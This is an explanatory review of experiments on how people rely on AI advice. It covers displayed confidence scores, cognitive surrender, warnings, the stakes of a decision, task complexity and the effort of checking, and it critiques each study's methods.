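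Teams had good reason to ignore the confidence scores, because different people had built the 16 agents and the same score could mean different things from different agents. In one example, an agent wrongly answered "carbon" with 93% confidence while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. Agreement between the agents was a better guide. Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right. The recordings capture only the reasons players said aloud, so a high score may have swayed some players who never mentioned it.

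The three sets of results are compatible. The logic puzzles were hard, with participants in a pilot study getting about 26% right when working alone, and the label was the main clue people had to whether a suggestion was good. The quiz players had their own knowledge, written explanations and a second agent to compare with the first. Nizri and colleagues changed the size of the numbers but not their order, which gave people little reason to treat one case differently from another. Displayed confidence probably matters most to people who have no other way to judge the advice, and they are also the least able to notice when it is misleading.

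### How self-confidence moves towards the model's

In a randomised experiment, Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifted towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this change could persist after the AI was gone. The drift made most participants' self-confidence less accurate.

Suppose a physician is right on 60% of scans, knows it, and works with a model that displays 90% confidence. If the physician's self-confidence rises to 75%, they will later reject advice from a second model that is right 70% of the time, although following it would be better. A skilled physician whose self-confidence falls too low can end up following advice that is worse than their own judgment.

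### How confidence changes after advice

Some change in confidence is justified, because the model's agreement or disagreement is evidence about whether the person's answer is right. In the earlier example of 100 scans, the physician's first answers were right on 70% of all scans, but on 86% of those where the model agreed and only 33% of those where it disagreed. If the physician knew these figures, their confidence should rise from 70% to 86% after agreement. After disagreement, it should fall to 67% if they switch to the model's answer and to 33% if they keep their own.

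*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people that found the same pattern after disagreement. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld published the experiment in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Participants had a short conversation with another player, predicted how much money that player had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had set it above or below each person's prediction so that it always conflicted. Participants were less confident afterwards, especially those who rejected the advice.

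This fall in confidence may have been reasonable, since anyone who took the estimate seriously had a reason to doubt their own prediction. The experiment had no group without advice, so some people might have become less confident simply because they had to answer twice. Those who rejected the advice also probably included many who had started out confident, and their confidence may have had more room to drop. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14% of the confident ones moved towards the advice, compared with 48% of the unconfident ones.

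Advice that often agrees with people can make them more confident, even when they are wrong. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 458 people sorted 100 images into ten classes and rated their certainty from 1 to 4. One group worked alone. A second saw the suggestions of an image classifier that was right on 77% of the images, and a third also saw how certain the classifier was. The researchers' statistical model gives the following average certainty for each group.

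| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
| Advice | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Advice with the classifier's certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Advice made people more certain overall, especially when their answers were wrong, so their certainty became a poorer guide to which answers needed checking. When people were also shown the classifier's certainty, their own became a better guide than it was without advice.

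These averages are taken over different mistakes. People who work alone make some errors that a good suggestion would have prevented. With advice, more of the remaining errors are likely to be ones where the classifier was wrong too, and people have some reason to feel certain when a usually reliable classifier gives the same answer. Taudien and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern after accounting for how hard each image was. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that showing the classifier's certainty made people accept fewer suggestions overall, including correct ones.

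Gor and colleagues saw that agreement among the parties, though usually a good sign, can falsely reassure a team and affect its decision. When one of the two agents repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time.

The evidence on longer, written advice is weaker. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked people to write plans for events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first experiment, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of events. People who declined it became more confident in themselves after finishing the task, perhaps because they were pleased to manage alone or wanted to justify their choice.

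In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive a plan or not. The two groups were equally confident on average after the task, although the researchers conclude that advice raises self-confidence. Compared with similar people without advice, those who received it ended slightly more confident if they began with low confidence and slightly less confident if they began with high confidence. This effect barely reached statistical significance and did not carry over to the next event, which everyone planned alone.

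The researchers had removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second experiment, people who received these plans included 17.9% of the removed steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone. Their plans were otherwise more complete, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5%. The advice therefore improved the plans overall but made people more likely to miss the steps it left out. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

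### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

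Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right. *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article about the experiments, reports that people consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with people who had no AI, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. They followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. *Cognitive Surrender*, another summary of the work, reports that using the AI raised people's confidence by 12 percentage points, even when its answer was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an even larger gap between confidence and accuracy in later experiments with questions about films, where confidence nearly doubled as accuracy fell.

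The 15-point drop is the clearest evidence of harm, because it means people got puzzles wrong that they would have solved alone. The 80% figure is harder to interpret because it includes people who would have been wrong anyway, and these puzzles are designed to produce wrong answers. Following a wrong answer, or feeling confident in it, also does not show that a person failed to think about it. By the comparison rule, both are reasonable for someone who believes the AI is better at such puzzles.

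Differences between participants somewhat support the idea that people were not checking the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who scored lower on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. This trait should have mattered less if people had been weighing up each answer. Surrender was also more common among people who trusted AI more, but that would be expected whether or not they thought carefully about its answers. Time pressure and rewards for right answers changed people's overall accuracy, but wrong AI answers still reduced it.

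### Whether warnings help

If people become too confident after taking advice, a warning might make them more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often wrong. One group saw plain advice, and the other three saw it in a changed form:

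- The disclaimer group read a closing sentence that reminded them to verify the information.
- The highlighting group saw words in red where the model had been less certain which word to produce.
- The implicit answer group saw an argument or calculation that led towards an answer without stating it.

On the LSAT questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice followed it at these rates.

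| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

People followed wrong advice less often in all three groups. With highlighting and implicit answers, they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, though this drop was not statistically significant. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing how often people followed correct advice by how often they followed wrong advice. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly.

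That result may be due to chance. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio, three for the LSAT questions and nine for the jars, where they used three definitions of following advice. Only the disclaimer's effect on the LSAT questions was significant, and it was barely so. It is also unclear why the disclaimer would work. It was the same on right and wrong advice, so it couldn't help people tell them apart. People who saw it spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, so there is little sign that it made them check more carefully. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

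The other two methods, highlighting unlikely words and giving implicit answers, have more obvious weaknesses. Highlighting does not reliably mark errors, because a model can give a low probability to the wording of a true statement and a high probability to the wording of a false one. People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Implicit answers took longer to use. In the jar task, people had to finish the calculation themselves, and they moved at least slightly towards good advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for plain advice.

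The warnings did little to make people's confidence more accurate. Across all the groups, confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer group did somewhat better, in that confidence among people who followed the advice rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Colombatto and colleagues also told participants that AI systems can make mistakes and to consider checking important information, but people who received the AI's plans still missed more of the omitted steps than people who planned alone.

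Telling people whether each decision was right may be more effective. Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence drifted less towards the AI's when they got this feedback immediately. Over many trials, people can also learn to correct for a model's misleading confidence scores. But immediate feedback is only possible when somebody knows the right answer soon after the decision. A physician may wait months to learn whether a scan showed a tumour, and an investor who rejects a recommendation may never find out whether it was sound.

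## How the stakes of a decision affect reliance

The stakes of a decision are what the decision-maker or other people could gain or lose from it. In most of the experiments described so far, participants who followed wrong advice lost little or nothing. A physician or a driver has much more to lose and might use a model's advice differently. When researchers raise the stakes, people often take longer to decide, but they follow wrong advice less in some experiments and more in others.

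### Three kinds of risk

Researchers often call the stakes "risk", a term that covers three different things. The first is money the participant can lose, such as a bonus that shrinks with each error. The second is harm described in the task's scenario, as when participants read that an invented disease is fatal. The third is danger in a real setting, such as a patient dying.

Money at stake gives participants a real reason to avoid errors, but the sums are usually small. A fictional scenario can describe any amount of harm, but participants know that nobody will suffer it and may not take much notice. In an online experiment, 221 people in Germany read about an AI that screened job applicants. One group read that the AI sent suitable applicants a contract straight away, and the other that it only invited them to an interview. The researchers expected the groups to rate the risk differently,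 but the ratings did not differ significantly.

Real danger is the hardest kind of risk to study because researchers cannot ethically create it, so they cannot assign it at random. *Clinicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which clinicians who perceived more risk were less favourable to AI-driven clinical decisions, although they did not trust AI significantly less. The survey recorded opinions rather than decisions, and clinicians who think AI is risky may be thinking of the model's errors rather than how ill the patient is.

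### Why the effect could go either way

Higher stakes do not change which of two answers is more likely to be right. A physician who is right on 70% of scans should follow a model that is right on 80%, whether an error costs £1 or £1,000, provided that both kinds of error cost the same. Stakes can still affect reliance in other ways, most obviously by making it worthwhile to check. Checking pays when

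reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

If a second look at a scan takes effort that the physician values at £5 and makes an error 2 percentage points less likely, it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than £250. People who follow this reasoning will check more as the stakes rise, and they will catch more of the model's mistakes if their checks are at all effective.

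Higher stakes can also change the best answer when one kind of error becomes worse than the other. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the physician should order further tests whenever the chance of a tumour is above 10%. The physician should then follow an AI verdict of "tumour" more readily than one of "no tumour", even if both are equally reliable. An experiment that measures only how often people follow advice would not show this difference.

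People under pressure may instead hand over more of the decision. Someone who doubts their own judgment may find an error easier to bear if the model made it too. But people who want to share the blame may prefer a human adviser. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments on loans, X-rays and industrial processes, in which human support scored higher than AI on both trust and responsibility. *Trusting under risk* (Fahnenstich, Rieger and Roesler, 2024) compares human and AI support for risky decisions.

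### Invented diagnoses

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) varied the money and the story together. The 52 participants diagnosed invented creatures called Blockies, each made of eight blocks, from images presented as X-rays. A creature had a bone disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list participants had studied. Participants diagnosed 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an image classifier. The classifier was right on 28 of the 40 images.

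Participants in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and the treatment safe. They expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. Those in the raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and saw an on-screen warning. They expected £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.

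With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate. The raised-stakes group also gave significantly more wrong answers on the images where the AI was wrong. Johnson also calculated RAIR (how often people took correct advice after a wrong first answer) and RSR (how often they kept a correct first answer against wrong advice).

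| | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median RAIR | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Median RSR | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.054 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the one in RSR comes close. Both suggest that people follow more advice, right or wrong, when the stakes are higher, with no sign that they get better at telling the two apart. Trust in the AI did not explain this, since the median trust score was 3.38 in both groups.

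How strongly the participants felt the difference in stakes is unclear. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5, even though the low-stakes group was diagnosing an invented mild disease. The groups also had different accuracy targets. Always copying the classifier would have scored 70%, enough to earn about £1 of the low-stakes group's smaller bonus but none of the raised-stakes group's larger one. The raised-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason not to copy, which makes its greater overreliance more surprising. But its 90% target may have convinced some participants that they could not succeed on their own.

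Another weakness is that each "first answer" came from the earlier round. People who look at an ambiguous image twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. With only two possible diagnoses, such a change looks the same as a switch to the AI's answer. This should affect both groups about equally, so it probably makes RSR look too low in both and does not explain the gap between them.

### Whether longer thinking helped

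Johnson also examined how the time people spent on a diagnosis related to what they decided. For images where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the estimates amount to

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 1.13t − 0.74s − 1.13ts

Here p is the chance that the person keeps the right answer, t is how much longer than average they took (in standard deviations), and s is 0 for low stakes and 1 for raised stakes. The constant a sets the starting level. The last term, the interaction between time and stakes, lets the effect of extra time differ between the two groups.

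Suppose that a low-stakes participant who takes an average amount of time has a 50% chance of keeping a right answer. The equation then gives these chances:

| Time taken | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less than average | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 32% |
| One standard deviation more than average | 76% | 32% |

Under low stakes, people who took longer were much more likely to resist wrong advice. Under raised stakes, this estimated benefit disappeared, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect of taking longer could be somewhat positive or negative. They therefore do not establish Johnson's conclusion that participants with more at stake deferred increasingly to wrong advice as they took longer.

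Even under low stakes, people who took longer were more inclined to keep their own answers, but they were not more discerning. They were also less likely to accept right advice. Each extra standard deviation of time was associated with 42% lower odds of accepting it. Johnson did not control how long people took, and hard images probably took longer, so these results don't show what would happen if people were made to slow down.

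Johnson suggests that people could not confirm their own judgments because the images were difficult, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. The experiment did not measure uncertainty or feelings of responsibility, so this explanation remains a guess.

People can rely on bad advice even when a scenario presents the stakes as high. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which participants placed too much trust in an unreliable AI. Interviews and survey answers indicated that they took the decisions seriously and did not want to harm innocent people. Researchers would need to compare these decisions with a trivial version of the same task to learn whether the high stakes increased reliance.

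### Film questions on which the AI was wrong

The largest set of experiments on stakes, the film experiments from the previous section in which confidence rose as accuracy fell, gave a different result. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Some stronger models often got all but the hardest question right, so the results do not show how accurate AI generally is on such questions.

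The first two experiments had no stakes. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. When people could ask the AI for help, the figures fell to 6% and 3%. The live model sometimes failed to respond in the first experiment, so from the second one onwards the researchers showed its saved answers instead.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They could gain or lose up to 60 cents, a small amount in itself but large relative to the base payment of £0.30. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence. In the fourth, they did not rate their confidence, and a reminder of the payments appeared with every question. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so participants could not avoid it.

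| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People asked the AI for help less often when money was at stake. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions in the third experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the fourth. In all three experiments, people with AI were more accurate when money was at stake, but still much less accurate than people who had no AI.

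Fewer requests for advice cannot fully explain the effect of stakes. In the fifth experiment, nobody could avoid the AI's answer, yet the share of right answers doubled from 7% to 14%. Some people must have seen the advice and rejected it, so stakes can also affect how people weigh advice they have seen. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere, so they cannot tell whether people relied on memory or on another source.

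The experiments cannot show whether the money made people more selective about which advice they followed. The advice was nearly always wrong, so anyone who became more reluctant to follow it would score better, even if they were just as reluctant to follow good advice. If the model had usually been right, the same reluctance could have lowered their scores.

### Why so few people said "I don't know"

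Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone with more than a 50% chance of being right. If p is that chance, the expected gain from an answer is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

which is below zero whenever p is less than 50%. Raising the payment to £10 each way would leave this threshold where it is, although it would make ignoring it more expensive.

By this standard, people with AI should have declined far more often. In the fourth experiment, participants with AI and money at stake answered 92% of the questions, getting 16% of all questions right and 76% wrong. Over six questions, that comes to an average loss of about 36 cents. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents, because they declined more questions and made fewer mistakes.

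The confidence ratings help to explain these losses. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. People with AI were confident enough, on average, for answering to seem a good bet. Their belief in the AI could explain why they answered so often, even if they took the money into account. However, the ratings are averages on a rough scale, and some people may have answered for other reasons, such as wanting to appear helpful.

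The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. They conclude that AI and stakes acted largely independently, which is true if one compares differences in percentage points. In the fourth experiment, money raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it. In proportion, though, the rate rose by about a quarter without AI and quadrupled with it. Whether stakes matter more or less with AI therefore depends on whether one compares percentage points or proportions. In either case, people with AI and money at stake declined far less often than people with neither.

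Being able to decline may be more useful when the AI can recommend declining. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues gave people AI recommendations in a betting task whose payoffs encouraged risk-taking. Participants undervalued the recommendations but still performed better with them, mainly because the advice helped them decide when not to bet. The language model in the film experiments almost always gave an answer, so it did not help people decide when to decline.

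### Losing money on hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also used money but did not allow people to decline. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. People are right about 55% of the time on this task, barely better than chance. The researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong.

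Each participant judged one set of reviews for a bonus of $0.50 per right answer. In a second set, they also lost $0.80 per wrong answer, which raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. A participant who was right 55% of the time would lose about 8.5 cents per review on average in that set. A third set had a time limit, which is covered in the discussion of time pressure.

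The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. This hardly changed their accuracy. Its effect on reliance depended on whether the AI explained its advice:

- With no explanation, people kept their right answers against wrong advice about 6% less often, and they accepted right advice about as often as before.
- When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about equally well.
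- When ChatGPT had written an explanation, people accepted about 5% less right advice and also resisted about 8% less wrong advice.

These differences are small and follow no simple pattern. In the statistical model, pressure had no clear effect on whether people accepted correct advice, but it was associated with weaker resistance to wrong advice, which weakly supports Johnson's result. The written explanations were a poor basis for longer thought, because ChatGPT justified whichever verdict it was given and could have argued for the opposite one.

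More risk-averse participants also accepted correct advice less often, whether the researchers measured risk aversion with a personality questionnaire or with choices between gambles. However, the questionnaire classified 35% of participants as risk-averse, while the gambles classified 70% that way.

### Danger that people can see

People seem to rely less on automation when they can see the danger and do something about it. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator with a car that steered itself. Drivers could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. They first drove in sunshine. The next drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly four times, and drivers believed half their payment depended on how well they drove.

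| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the car, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time spent looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. But the swerves that raised the stakes also gave drivers a reason to think the car was steering badly. A driver who took over from a swerving car may have been judging its competence, and might have done the same with nothing to lose. The rain, swerves and money were all introduced together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Everybody also made the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this order would have worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it.

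Virtual reality offers a cleaner test because researchers can change the danger without changing the automation. In one experiment from Hösterey's doctoral research, 65 participants had to work out the state of the atmosphere on an imaginary planet, choose a coating to protect a virtual ramp, and then walk across it. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp could break under them. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some trials and 70 metres in others.

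One group had an aid that narrowed down the possible diagnoses, and the other had one that gave the exact diagnosis. Participants with the exact diagnosis could go ahead without looking at the instruments, though the researchers had asked them to verify it. They checked more of the instrument readings at a height of 70 metres than at half a metre, and took longer to decide. Reported trust did not change with height.

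This is good evidence that danger can make people check more, even when they know the fall is simulated. It does not show that participants would have caught a mistake, because the aids were always right. Danger also reduced the difference in checking between the two aids, but participants still checked less with the exact diagnosis than with the less specific aid at both heights.

Hösterey also found that trust ratings predicted behaviour only under risk, and then only when the rating was a single question. People can follow a system they distrust if its mistakes have no consequences for them. This might be one reason why trust and reliance so often don't match in low-stakes experiments. Even under risk, Hösterey considers trust ratings only a limited substitute for observing what people do.

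### Whether people can check

Differences in whether participants could check the AI's advice could explain much of the disagreement between studies. Hösterey's participants had instruments that could confirm or refute the diagnosis, and Ebinger and colleagues' drivers could look at the road, so extra effort could help them judge the advice. Participants who judged hotel reviews had almost nothing to go on, so they could think for 40% longer without learning much. Johnson's participants had a list of symptoms to look for, but they were novices and the images were often ambiguous. If more thought leaves people just as uncertain and more worried about being wrong, they may be more inclined to defer to the AI.

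The film experiments fit this account less well. People without AI got about 28% of the questions right, so some participants remembered the films and could have used their memories to reject the AI's answer. Others had no way to check it unless they searched elsewhere, but they could decline to answer when money was at stake. Johnson's participants had to choose a diagnosis, and Haduong and Smith's had to choose an answer for each review, so people who doubted both their own answer and the AI's could not express that doubt.

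The experiments also differed in whether participants had to ask for the AI's advice. In two of the film experiments, they could respond to higher stakes by not asking, while Johnson showed a recommendation with every image. This difference cannot fully explain why the film results differed from Johnson's, because higher stakes still reduced reliance in the last film experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

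Marcoccia and colleagues tested stakes on 2,508 people and found higher accuracy with AI each time, while Johnson's result comes from 52 people and was close to the threshold of significance. The evidence that stakes can reduce reliance on wrong advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can increase it. Johnson's study and Haduong and Smith's show more convincingly that people can spend more time on a decision without relying on advice any better.

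None of these experiments varied both the stakes and people's ability to check the advice. Researchers could test both with Johnson's images by giving half of the participants in each group a tool that measures the symptoms. If the explanation is right, higher stakes should improve reliance among participants with the tool, but improve it little or make it somewhat worse among those without it.

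## How task complexity, the cost of checking and time pressure affect reliance

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a model when a task is complex, as is commonly believed, because complexity changes several things at once. It makes people less accurate on their own, which is a reason to follow the model, but it may make the model less accurate too. It also makes advice harder to check, so people may catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

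Relying more on a model when a task is complex can be sensible or harmful, depending on how much accuracy the person and the model each lose. Suppose a physician is right on 90% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones, while a model is right on 85% and 70%. When the two disagree, the physician should keep their own answer on clear scans and follow the model on blurred ones. But if the model is right on only 50% of blurred scans, the physician should keep their own answer on both.

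### What makes a task complex

A task that one researcher calls complex may have little in common with another researcher's complex task. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, reviewed 127 papers with experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that few had considered complexity when designing the task. They proposed measuring it with three counts, which they adapted from earlier work by Robert Wood:

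- Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information a person has to process.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps the task takes.
- Dynamic complexity is the amount by which the information or the steps change along the way.

For example, a participant might read seven facts about a defendant, predict whether that person will reoffend, look at a model's prediction and then give a final answer. The model's prediction counts as an eighth piece of information, so the task has a component complexity of 8, a coordinative complexity of 3 and a dynamic complexity of 0.

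In Wood's theory, overall complexity is a weighted sum of the three counts, but it is not clear what the weights should be. Salimzadeh and her co-authors therefore kept the counts separate, which means they cannot rank a task with 12 facts and 1 step against one with 4 facts and 10 steps.

The counts also miss some of what makes a task hard. A crowded chart counts the same as a simple table, and leaving out a fact people need would lower the count but make the task harder. Explanations add to the count even when they make the decision easier. Each repetition of a task counts as another step, so 50 easy questions have a coordinative complexity of at least 50.

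The tasks with the most information tended to have higher stakes and to require expertise, so a simple task in one paper and a complex task in another often differ in their stakes and kinds of participants too. Experiments that change only the complexity of a single task give better evidence of how complexity affects reliance.

### More information and more switching

Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, reports an experiment in which 258 participants chose routes for three trips, trying to keep both travel time and cost low. They had to consider four, eight or twelve features, such as traffic and weather. They chose a route, saw an AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI was wrong on one of the three trips.

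| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| RAIR | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| RSR | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| Right final answers | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Right final answers after first disagreeing with the AI | 61% | 40% | 50% |

People with more features to consider switched to the AI's route more often. They accepted more correct advice but also kept fewer of their own correct answers, so they were not better at telling good advice from bad. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly. Salimzadeh suggests that complexity lowered their self-confidence, but the experiment did not measure self-confidence.

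Anyone who copied the AI every time would have been right on 67% of trips. People given four features did better than this, but people given eight or twelve did not. Judged by overall accuracy, the people who switched most still relied on the AI too little, though they also accepted more of its mistakes.

The changes in RAIR and RSR are less certain than they appear in the table. Each participant saw only one piece of wrong advice, so their RSR comes from at most one decision. On simple trips, many people probably made no mistake that the AI could have corrected, so RAIR is undefined for them. If the averages count these people as zero, average RAIR would rise with complexity even if people treated the advice the same way.

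Uncertainty changed how the number of features affected accuracy. Some participants planned a trip for the present and saw exact figures, while others planned one for two weeks later and saw forecasts with ranges and probabilities. Among people who had first disagreed with the AI, those who saw exact figures were steadily less accurate as the number of features rose. Those who saw forecasts were least accurate with eight features and did better with twelve.

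Salimzadeh interprets the improvement at twelve features as more appropriate reliance, and suggests that people relied more on the AI because the task seemed to exceed their abilities. But if the AI is usually right when it disagrees with a person, someone who always switches to its answer will also score well on this measure. The improvement could therefore come from people copying a model that was more accurate than they were, even if they were no better at judging when it was wrong.

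Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, found that high complexity and uncertainty made groups less accurate and increased their disagreement with the AI. This does not necessarily mean that the groups took less advice than they would have on easier tasks. People who get worse at a task reach the AI's answer on their own less often, so disagreement can rise even when they take more advice. In the individual experiment, the switching rate nearly doubled when trips had twelve features instead of four, but the share of final answers that matched the AI's was 55% rather than 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

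### Searching for relevant posts

*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) asked people to search a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic in a fictional city. About 36% of the posts mentioned illness in the easy version and about 9% in the hard version. Some participants had help from an AI, which suggested ten more posts once they had tagged three and updated its suggestions after every tag. The analysis included 307 people with these suggestions and 85 without.

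Participants acted on the AI's suggestions 50% of the time in the easy version of the task and 57% in the hard one. Difficulty had a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. The suggestions were less accurate in the hard version, so Ha and her co-authors conclude that people relied on the AI too much when the task was difficult.

When only one post in eleven was relevant, even a mediocre suggestion may have been better than picking a post from the map, so it made sense for participants to use the suggestions more. Checking took little effort, because they could read any post by moving the cursor over it. Only 1.5% of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant in the easy version, and 3.0% in the hard one. This increase does not show that they checked less carefully, because an equally careful person would accept more irrelevant posts if the AI suggested more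 of them.

Participants also reported slightly more trust in the AI on the easy task, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08. This is weak evidence that people trust AI more on simple tasks, and Salimzadeh found no effect of complexity on trust.

### Mazes and the effort of checking

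Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied more directly how much effort checking took. Across five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on a fixed share of the mazes, 20% in most of the studies.

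Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

When no path was shown, people accepted wrong AI suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in hard ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than giving no explanation, since people still had to trace the route themselves.

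Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice between effort and accuracy. They describe the choice in words, but it amounts to the rule in the previous section for when checking pays. For someone who would otherwise copy the AI, the rule becomes

B × (r − q) > c

B is the benefit of a right answer, r is the person's chance of being right after checking, q is the AI's chance of being right, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person who checks is right 96% of the time. Checking then earns an extra 50 × (0.96 − 0.80) = 8 cents on average. The invented efforts below show how the same person could behave differently in each case.

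| Maze and explanation | Effort of checking | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, no path | 2 cents | Checks |
| Easy, highlighted path | 1 cent | Checks |
| Hard, no path | 20 cents | Copies the AI |
| Hard, written directions | 18 cents | Copies the AI |
| Hard, highlighted path | 5 cents | Checks |

The highlighted path saves effort in both mazes but changes the decision only in the hard one. People value their effort differently, so overreliance in a group should fall gradually as checking becomes worthwhile for more of its members.

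The inequality also shows why complexity does not always increase reliance. If the AI were right on only half of the hard mazes, checking would gain this person 50 × 0.46 = 23 cents, and they would check even without the path. But if they did not know the AI had become less accurate and still believed it was right 80% of the time, they would go on copying.

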